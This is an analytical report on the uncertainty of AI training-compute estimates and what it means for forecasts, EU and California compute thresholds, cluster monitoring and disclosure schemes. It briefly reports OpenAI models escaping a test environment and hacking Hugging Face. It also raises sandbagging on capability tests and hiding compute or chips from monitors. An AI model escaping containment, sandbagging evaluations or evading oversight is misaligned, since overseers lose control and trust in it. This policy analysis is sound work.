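For the start of 2025, Epoch AI assumes a 100-day training run on $3 billion of hardware. At the middle of its range for chip prices, that gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to its estimate for Grok 3. In the median case, spending reaches $200 billion by 2030, computing speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year and runs get 13% longer each year, which gives about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

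Those inputs imply growth of 2.3-fold a year, from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years, rather than the "about 3x" that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, total compute grows 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, which makes the 2030 run 4.5 times smaller than the trend implies.

The table shows how far each input could move the date when the largest run reaches a given size, assuming growth of 3.4-fold a year.

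| Input | Range for 2030 | Ratio | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest cluster | $30 billion to $1 trillion | 33 | 34 months |
| Speed per dollar | Up to a factor of 10 | 10 | 23 months |
| Length of run | 100 days to 9 months | 2.7 | 10 months |

Spending matters most by a wide margin. Epoch AI describes its uncertainty about 2030 spending as a factor of about 300, but its scenarios differ by a factor of only 33. For the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, however, spending matters less than the total number of models and how compute is spread among them. By 2030 the largest runs will be far above 10^26 in every scenario, so making them even larger adds few models to the count. Using the spread of compute from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by a factor of 2.

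Epoch AI used power estimates to check whether its forecast was plausible. It first assumed $300 billion for the largest cluster in 2030, but cut this to $200 billion because training all the predicted models would have needed too much electricity. The cut delays the largest training run by four months. Epoch AI expected about 100 GW of AI data-centre capacity worldwide by 2030. Its data-centre list already implies about 44 GW, so the power limit may have been too strict.

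#### When the leading developers run out of room

Chip totals matter more to another forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows only until they use a large share of it. After that, their growth depends on how fast companies build new chips and data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

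Suppose these three companies start with 25% of the world's computing power, and their computing power grows 4-fold a year. How soon they reach half depends on two uncertain figures.

| Starting share | Growth of world total | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7-fold a year | 28 months |
| 25% | 2.7-fold a year | 21 months |
| 30% | 2.7-fold a year | 16 months |
| 25% | 3.3-fold a year | 43 months |

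Both growth rates come from Epoch AI's chip data. Its latest sales trend implies that the world's stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, while its older figure for growth in capacity is 3.3-fold. Using the older rate instead of the newer one doubles the wait, a bigger change than the whole uncertainty about the starting share produces. The wait is so sensitive because the share rises only as fast as the leading developers' computing power outgrows the world's stock. A planner who used the older rate would expect nearly two more years of rapid growth at the leading developers.

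### Timelines to automated AI research

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work usually combine training compute with algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses effective compute to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more for programming than all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the original method, which estimates the effective compute required from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The forecasters considered this method weak because nobody knows what task length would be enough.

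If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a threefold error in training compute moves the forecast date by only four months, and may not move it at all. The forecast estimates the compute required by extending a trend in past models. If the figures for those models are also three times too high, the requirement is too high by the same factor and the errors cancel. The same bias would not cancel when a model's compute is compared with a legal threshold, because the threshold is fixed in FLOP.

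Judgements about capability have changed the forecast much more. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a compute estimate would have to be wrong by roughly a factor of ten to move the date of reaching a given threshold that far.

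The group shortened its forecasts again in November, by a larger amount, in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

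All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that a company would value more than all its human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main model, run with the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, but extending a trend in how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them work gives mid-2028.

A milestone that is 24 months away at the old rate of progress would be 18 months away at 1.3 times that rate and eight months away at 3 times. METR's range therefore moves the date by ten months, more than twice as much as a threefold error in compute would, and any further acceleration would widen the gap. Outsiders can't check the pace of progress because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

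## How compute errors affect legal thresholds

Several laws now apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. An error in estimating compute that shifts a forecast by a few months can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a law covers a model. The published estimates for many leading models are too rough to show whether they exceed these thresholds.

### The thresholds in force

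The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. However, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since August 2026.

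A lower threshold helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". General-purpose models carry lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission's draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its small reference models, which academics and nonprofits had built for research, were unrepresentative.

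Most of the duties in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, apply only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (quoted by the California Department of Technology). A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

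| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus the type of output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 53, frontier model | 10^26 operations | A few duties |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Most duties |

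*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's definitions are harder to change than the EU's. While SB 53 was still a bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. One criterion for its recommendations is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Judging by outside estimates so far, a compute threshold does badly on that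 criterion for closed models.

### How public estimates matter

Lawmakers use public estimates to decide where to set a compute threshold, and journalists and campaigners use them to identify companies that may have crossed it. An entry in Epoch AI's database doesn't itself impose any legal duties, because developers calculate and report their own compute.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They thought regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that 10^25 would capture too many. Their forecast of how many models 10^25 would capture was extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

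Suppose a legislator in April 2025 had wanted a law to cover the 15 models trained with the most compute. Public estimates then put about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. If the number of models fell smoothly between those two levels, a threshold of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered 15. But if every estimate had been three times too high, only models with estimates above 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP would actually have exceeded the threshold, and the law would have covered about four.

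Companies that modify someone else's model may also need an outside estimate. Under the EU guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the limit at 3.2 × 10^24. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10, so the real limit could be between 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^25. A company that can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure can use a fixed limit instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model poses systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

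### The chance of misclassifying a model

Suppose the published estimate for a model is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. To find the chance that the true figure is under 10^26, assume that the error is lognormal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An estimate is then as likely to be twice too high as twice too low. If F is the factor by which the 90% interval extends either way:

chance of being under the threshold = Φ(−1.645 × ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ ln F)

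Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and 90% of the curve is within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. For Epoch AI's "Confident" label, F is 3, so the calculation is −1.645 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = −1.04, and Φ(−1.04) is 15%. The table gives the chance for other estimates and labels.

| Estimate ÷ threshold | Confident (F = 3) | Likely (F = 10) | Speculative (F = 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
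| 1.5 | 27% | 39% | 42% |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |

The same percentages apply to models with estimates below the threshold. A model whose estimate is half the threshold and labelled "Likely" has a 31% chance of being above the threshold.

Applying the formula to Epoch AI's August 2026 figures shows how little some of them reveal about a model's legal status:

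| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Threshold | Appears to be | Chance this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 10^25 | Above | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 10^25 | Below | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 10^25 | Below | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 10^26 | Below | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 10^26 | Above | 22% |

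On average, about two of these five classifications would be wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 both appear to be below the European threshold, but if the errors in their compute estimates are independent, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one is above it.

These percentages assume that Epoch AI's intervals are accurate. Smaller models are more common than larger ones, so a high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate for a smaller model than an underestimate for a larger one. If the intervals don't already account for this, and the number of models above a threshold halves with each tenfold increase in the threshold, the 31% in the second row becomes 47%.

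### Which compute counts

An outsider with the exact number of operations could still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold by counting the wrong ones. Erben and colleagues suggest including an operation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it produce training material that depends on the model's current state?

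Initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all pass the first test. The second matters most when a model learns from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games, but only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. (AlphaGo Zero isn't a general-purpose model, so the AI Act's thresholds wouldn't apply to it.)

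This framework doesn't count compute used for failed experiments, because they don't update the final model. It also excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because such data resembles an ordinary dataset. The EU guidelines do count compute used to generate synthetic data.

| Computation | JRC study's proposal | EU guidelines | SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
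| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Excluded | Included | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Excluded | Included | Not mentioned |

Epoch AI's estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so they can be lower than the total that counts under EU law even when they contain no error. Microsoft's phi-4 used an unusually large amount of synthetic data, and generating it took compute equal to about 25% of the budget for initial training. If a tracker estimated a similar model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, adding a quarter would raise the total to about 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25.

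Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a large "teacher", can make a much larger difference. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student 2 × 10^24. Under the JRC study's method, the student's total would include its own training and the compute the teacher used to produce outputs for it, which might still come to well under 10^25 FLOP. But the EU guidelines also count the compute used to train the teacher, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so the student's total would be over 3 × 10^26. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a larger one called Behemoth, so Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 4 Maverick may be far below the model's total under EU rules.

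Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, its training compute could be counted as 10^26 FLOP or as 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest single figure, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

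#### A developer's own figure is also an estimate

The JRC study proposes that developers calculate their compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the numbers of parameters and tokens. For 23 models with enough public data, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study recommends combining them with a geometric mean in its main text but with a harmonic mean in its annex. The harmonic mean is lower whenever the two results differ, so the choice could decide whether a model exceeds the European threshold. If one method gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.2 × 10^24, which is below it.

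To reduce paperwork, the study also proposes letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute. A developer that had tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could then have used up to 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP and crossed the threshold without noticing.

Small amounts of compute can still affect a model's abilities. The research institute AllenAI raised its Tülu 405B model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 by training it to produce answers that people prefer. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total compute. Erben and colleagues would therefore let the regulator ask about a technique even if it falls under the 20% limit.

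### The Hugging Face case

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. California decided that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The incident could have fallen outside the reporting rules for either of two reasons. First, the rules concern frontier models, which are defined by a compute threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of its 2026 models, so outsiders can't check whether they meet it. Second, the incident may not have counted as a "critical safety incident". SB 53 limits this term mainly to cases of death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,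 in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The harm definition is the more likely reason. Breaking into a website would rarely injure anyone or cost $1 billion, so the incident may not have met it. If it didn't, lowering the compute threshold wouldn't have made the incident reportable. Outsiders can't easily check how the state applies the definition, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

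In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's earlier and broader bill. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

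The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers and possible limits on AI that designs its own successors. The main proposals don't include a new compute threshold, which also suggests the state saw the definition of an incident as the larger gap. But the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes companies that have never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold would matter much less.

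### Is compute the right measure?

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the JRC study, and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what their developers must do. The JRC study gives several reasons for choosing compute: developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model, and it tends to rise with both capability and cost.

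A compute threshold can misclassify some models without much harm if regulators can correct the errors later. The EU can exempt a model above its threshold and designate one below it. The definitions in California's SB 53 allow neither, so a badly placed threshold does more harm there.

Epoch AI raised three objections in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, whose employer is subject to these laws.

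Some compute improves a model much more than other compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a difficult science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's initial training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could receive similar extra training, improve as much and stay under the 10^26 threshold. Part of o1's advantage comes from computing for longer when it answers, though, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain.

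Epoch AI's second objection is that the usual compute total leaves out important work, including distillation, synthetic data and the training of reward models, which grade another model's answers. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Better accounting rules can address part of this objection, as the European rules do for distillation. But broader rules require more information that outsiders don't have.

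The third is that tools such as web search and coding software make a model more capable without further training. Erben and colleagues discuss a related problem, techniques that improve a model's answers by using more compute when it answers. They consider these techniques outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, because the companies that use a model apply them later. The same argument could apply to tools, but it doesn't make compute a better guide to what the finished product can do.

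Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in models with the most compute, and doesn't conclude that governments should stop using compute as a measure. It recommends adding capability tests, or regulating companies and uses instead of individual models.

#### The alternatives

Capability tests measure what regulators care about, but they can only be run once the model exists. Results also depend on how testers phrase the questions, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. A capability threshold therefore can't fully replace a threshold that applies before training.

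Revenue is easier to check, especially for listed companies, but it describes the company rather than the model. A start-up with no revenue that raised $2 billion and spent it all on training wouldn't be a large frontier developer under SB 53, even if its model took 10^27 FLOP to train. Revenue is therefore better for exempting small companies than for measuring risk.

A threshold based on training spending would cover that start-up. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, which is about right for 8-bit arithmetic, but 16-bit arithmetic would cost twice as much. The threshold would also need a rule on whether to include salaries and experiments. And because a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year, $7 million would buy 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP after five years.

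Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The threshold would then rise automatically as larger models were trained, but any error in the estimate for the largest one would make the threshold wrong by the same factor. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27.

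### Should the threshold go up or down?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, while the JRC study proposed raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 to limit the number of models regulators would have to examine. But Anthropic's December disclosure showed that some of the year's most advanced models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level can miss models that regulators would want to see. The study also warned that rapid efficiency gains might require lower thresholds.

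Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would also make GPT-5 easier to classify. The chance that its estimate puts it on the wrong side would fall from 42% to 18%, because the estimate is further from the lower threshold. Models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 would become harder to classify, but a revenue test like California's would exempt their developers if they earned less than $500 million a year.

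A lower threshold would become outdated too. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, they would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more old and ordinary models. The EU can also designate individual models, which avoids some of this problem if the regulator can recognise the capable ones.

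### Monitoring large clusters

Some proposed international agreements would monitor large clusters of AI chips to control who can train advanced models. One, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods, on the assumption that any cluster large enough to use them dangerously would be monitored. The commenter backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this assumption, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to use such methods dangerously. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, thought the main consequence was that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

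Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

Reaching 10^26 FLOP doesn't require a large cluster if the operator can wait a year. About 8,000 H100s would be enough, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The chips and their servers would draw about 10 MW before cooling, and Epoch AI's list of data centres is likely to miss sites under 100 MW. If Fable 5 took only 10^26 FLOP, the same efficiency gain would reduce the requirement to about 2,600 chips.

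A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster just under that limit could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. An agreement would need a limit less than a tenth as high to detect the 8,000-chip cluster, and inspectors would then have to check many more sites. They would also need to track chip sales, since a secret operator could split the chips between several buildings.

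## Disclosure and auditing as alternatives to outside estimates

Developers know how much compute they used, data-centre operators meter their electricity, and companies keep accounts. Reported figures could therefore replace many outside estimates. The main schemes, two of which are still proposals, differ in who checks the figures and who can see them.

| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | Who checks | What becomes public |
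|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation | AI developers, to the EU's AI Office on request | AI Office | Nothing on compute, unless the developer publishes it |
| Verified compute disclosures (proposed) | AI developers, to the public | Outside auditor | Share of computing used for each purpose |
| EU data-centre database | Operators, to the European Commission | Consultants reviewed the first round | Aggregated figures |
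| US data-centre survey (proposed) | Operators, to the Energy Information Administration | Not yet specified | Aggregated figures |
| Stock-market filings | Companies, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Accounting firm, for the annual accounts | Nearly everything, apart from some contract terms |

### Compute records under EU law

The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a form for recording the amount of compute, how the developer measured or estimated it, the training time and the energy used. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request the completed form, and national authorities can request it through the Office.

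Officials have to protect trade secrets, so outsiders will see the compute figure only if the developer publishes it, which the code encourages developers to consider. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models that pose systemic risk. A model's inclusion on the list would suggest that it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but not how much more. The Commission can also add models below that threshold.

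### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish audited reports on what their chips are doing. They want outsiders to be able to verify a slowdown in AI development, so the reports would separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or customer responsible. Entries for research jobs also identify the code, the datasets and any further jobs they start.
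2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the share of computing used for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report, which lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

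In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that improves capabilities and 2% to serve customers whose data it then trains on. It uses 19% to serve other customers, 4% to check for misuse and 4% for other research. The remaining 7% is idle.

Dean and Larsen think this basic version would be too easy to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to deceive the auditor. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". An error of six percentage points would hardly matter for a company that reported using 66% of its computing to improve capabilities. If it reported 20%, though, the true share could be from 14% to 26%.

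These reports wouldn't give any particular model's training compute. They also wouldn't reveal how many chips a company uses for research, unless it published its total. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 has an interval of 840,000 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents, so a 64% share could be anywhere from 540,000 to 1.1 million. Chip-hours also don't measure utilization. An auditor could estimate a model's compute much better than outsiders can, because the auditor could see in the logs which jobs contributed to it.

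Anthropic has published a simpler version of such a report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a breakdown of its computing. In it, the company says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

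One week may not be typical. If a training run using half of the research computing ended just before the week began, and its chips then stood idle, safety's share would double without any change in safety work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs much less computing than training a leading model, so the share is a poor measure of overall effort.

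### Data-centre reporting

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of power for their computers must report their energy and water use every year. The European Commission collects the data and publishes aggregated results on an online dashboard.

In the first round, about 770 data centres reported, or 36% of those that should have, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The 87% in that title describes only the data centres that reported. If they used 36% of the electricity, and the others got half of theirs from renewable sources, the renewable share for both groups together would be 63%.

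Governments were partly responsible for the low response. According to Dietrich's *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025), 21 countries still lacked the national rules needed for reporting at the end of January 2025, and operators in three countries couldn't report at all because nobody had been appointed to run the process. The Green Web Foundation, which tracks the sustainability of internet services, knew of no penalties for failing to report. Concerns about confidentiality then compromised the second round, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

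The United States has no comparable national data yet. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres with at least 1 MW of capacity for computers. It expects 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the AI Index's count of 5,427 American data centres. The survey would leave out small sites and would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, as 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) explains.

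The EIA's notice doesn't specify whether operators would have to respond. In 2026 the agency ran voluntary pilots in three areas, where it identified 196 companies with data centres, but Voltgrid News found no published results. Most European operators didn't report even when the law required it, so a voluntary survey could have large gaps.

A good response to the 2027 survey could settle some of the questions that planners now answer by assumption. For example, records of capacity and consumption at 1,400 sites would help test Berkeley Lab's assumption that data centres use about half of the grid capacity they request. The survey would collect data for 2026, so planners would still need forecasts, but they could start them from measured consumption.

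Utilities could provide figures to check against those from operators. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities, including those in PJM's region, to report customers using at least 50 MW to a register of large loads. Congress also passed a bill on 1 December that requires the EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, an existing survey of utilities. If an operator reported 300 GWh for a site and the utility had supplied 400 GWh, officials would know to investigate.

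### Stock-market filings

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, and investors can sue if important statements in a prospectus are false. Anthropic first filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from 17 November, states on the cover that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. A filing's reliability therefore depends mainly on the company's legal liability and on the firm that audits its annual accounts.

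Even with exact figures from the filing, databases could differ on how much to count as AI investment. Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, the sale would raise $61.1 billion, of which $59.3 billion would go to Anthropic and $1.7 billion to existing shareholders. A database could record the full amount, record only the part that goes to Anthropic, or leave out the sale because it isn't venture investment. The sale could add more than twice as much to Stanford HAI's corporate total as all public offerings and minority stakes did in 2025.

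Financial accounts are better evidence of spending, though they still leave the amount of computing uncertain. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If all of the $10 billion went on computing at $2 per H100-hour, it would pay for about 2.3 million H100s running throughout the quarter, or 1.5 million at $3 per hour. Policymakers also cannot infer the size of a single training run from the total. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would account for only about 1.4% of the quarter's spending.

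Accounts from companies that do more than AI also need a shared definition of AI spending. An accounting firm can check how much Amazon spent on equipment, but no accounting standard determines how much of that counts as AI spending. The OECD's work on national accounts may eventually lead to common rules. Even then, outsiders would struggle to check private companies that don't publish accounts.

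### Published figures that can't be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their models' pretraining loss in late 2026, but the figures are on different scales. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has 0.243. Lower is better, but this gap doesn't show that Anthropic was far ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company tested its models on its own data and used its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. OpenAI's test data came from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

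The companies also divide text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one company's model uses 1.3 tokens per word with a loss of 0.9 per token, and another's uses 2 tokens per word with a loss of 0.6. The second model's loss is a third lower per token but slightly higher per word, at 1.2 compared with 1.17.

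OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to adjust for. The arithmetic is easy, but both companies would have to test their models on the same text, and that text could not have been in either model's training data. An independent body could keep a private collection of such text. A model trained on more computer code would still have an advantage if the collection contained a lot of code.

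Comparisons between one company's models can be misleading too. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a new way of dividing text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens contain more text on average, each is harder to predict, which could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later speed-up look larger. The 2024 change can't explain why progress was faster in 2026, however. Mowshowitz doubts that the speed-up is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small.

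Pretraining loss also misses any improvement from later training. The loss of o3 is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

### Secrets, costs and favourable classification

Companies object that disclosure helps their competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the loss data gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry group, wants the EU's data-centre rules to balance transparency against business confidentiality.

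Auditors can protect many secrets by publishing their conclusions without all the evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR was free to disclose that information had been removed and say whether the findings depended on it. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they couldn't see.

Publishing only totals also protects individual companies, unless there are very few of them. If a region has two data centres, each owner can subtract its own electricity use from the total to find the other's, so statistical agencies usually withhold such figures. For training compute, the AI Office could compare developers' confidential figures with outside estimates and publish the typical error. An average error across 20 models, such as a factor of 2.5, would help forecasters without revealing any one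 model's compute.

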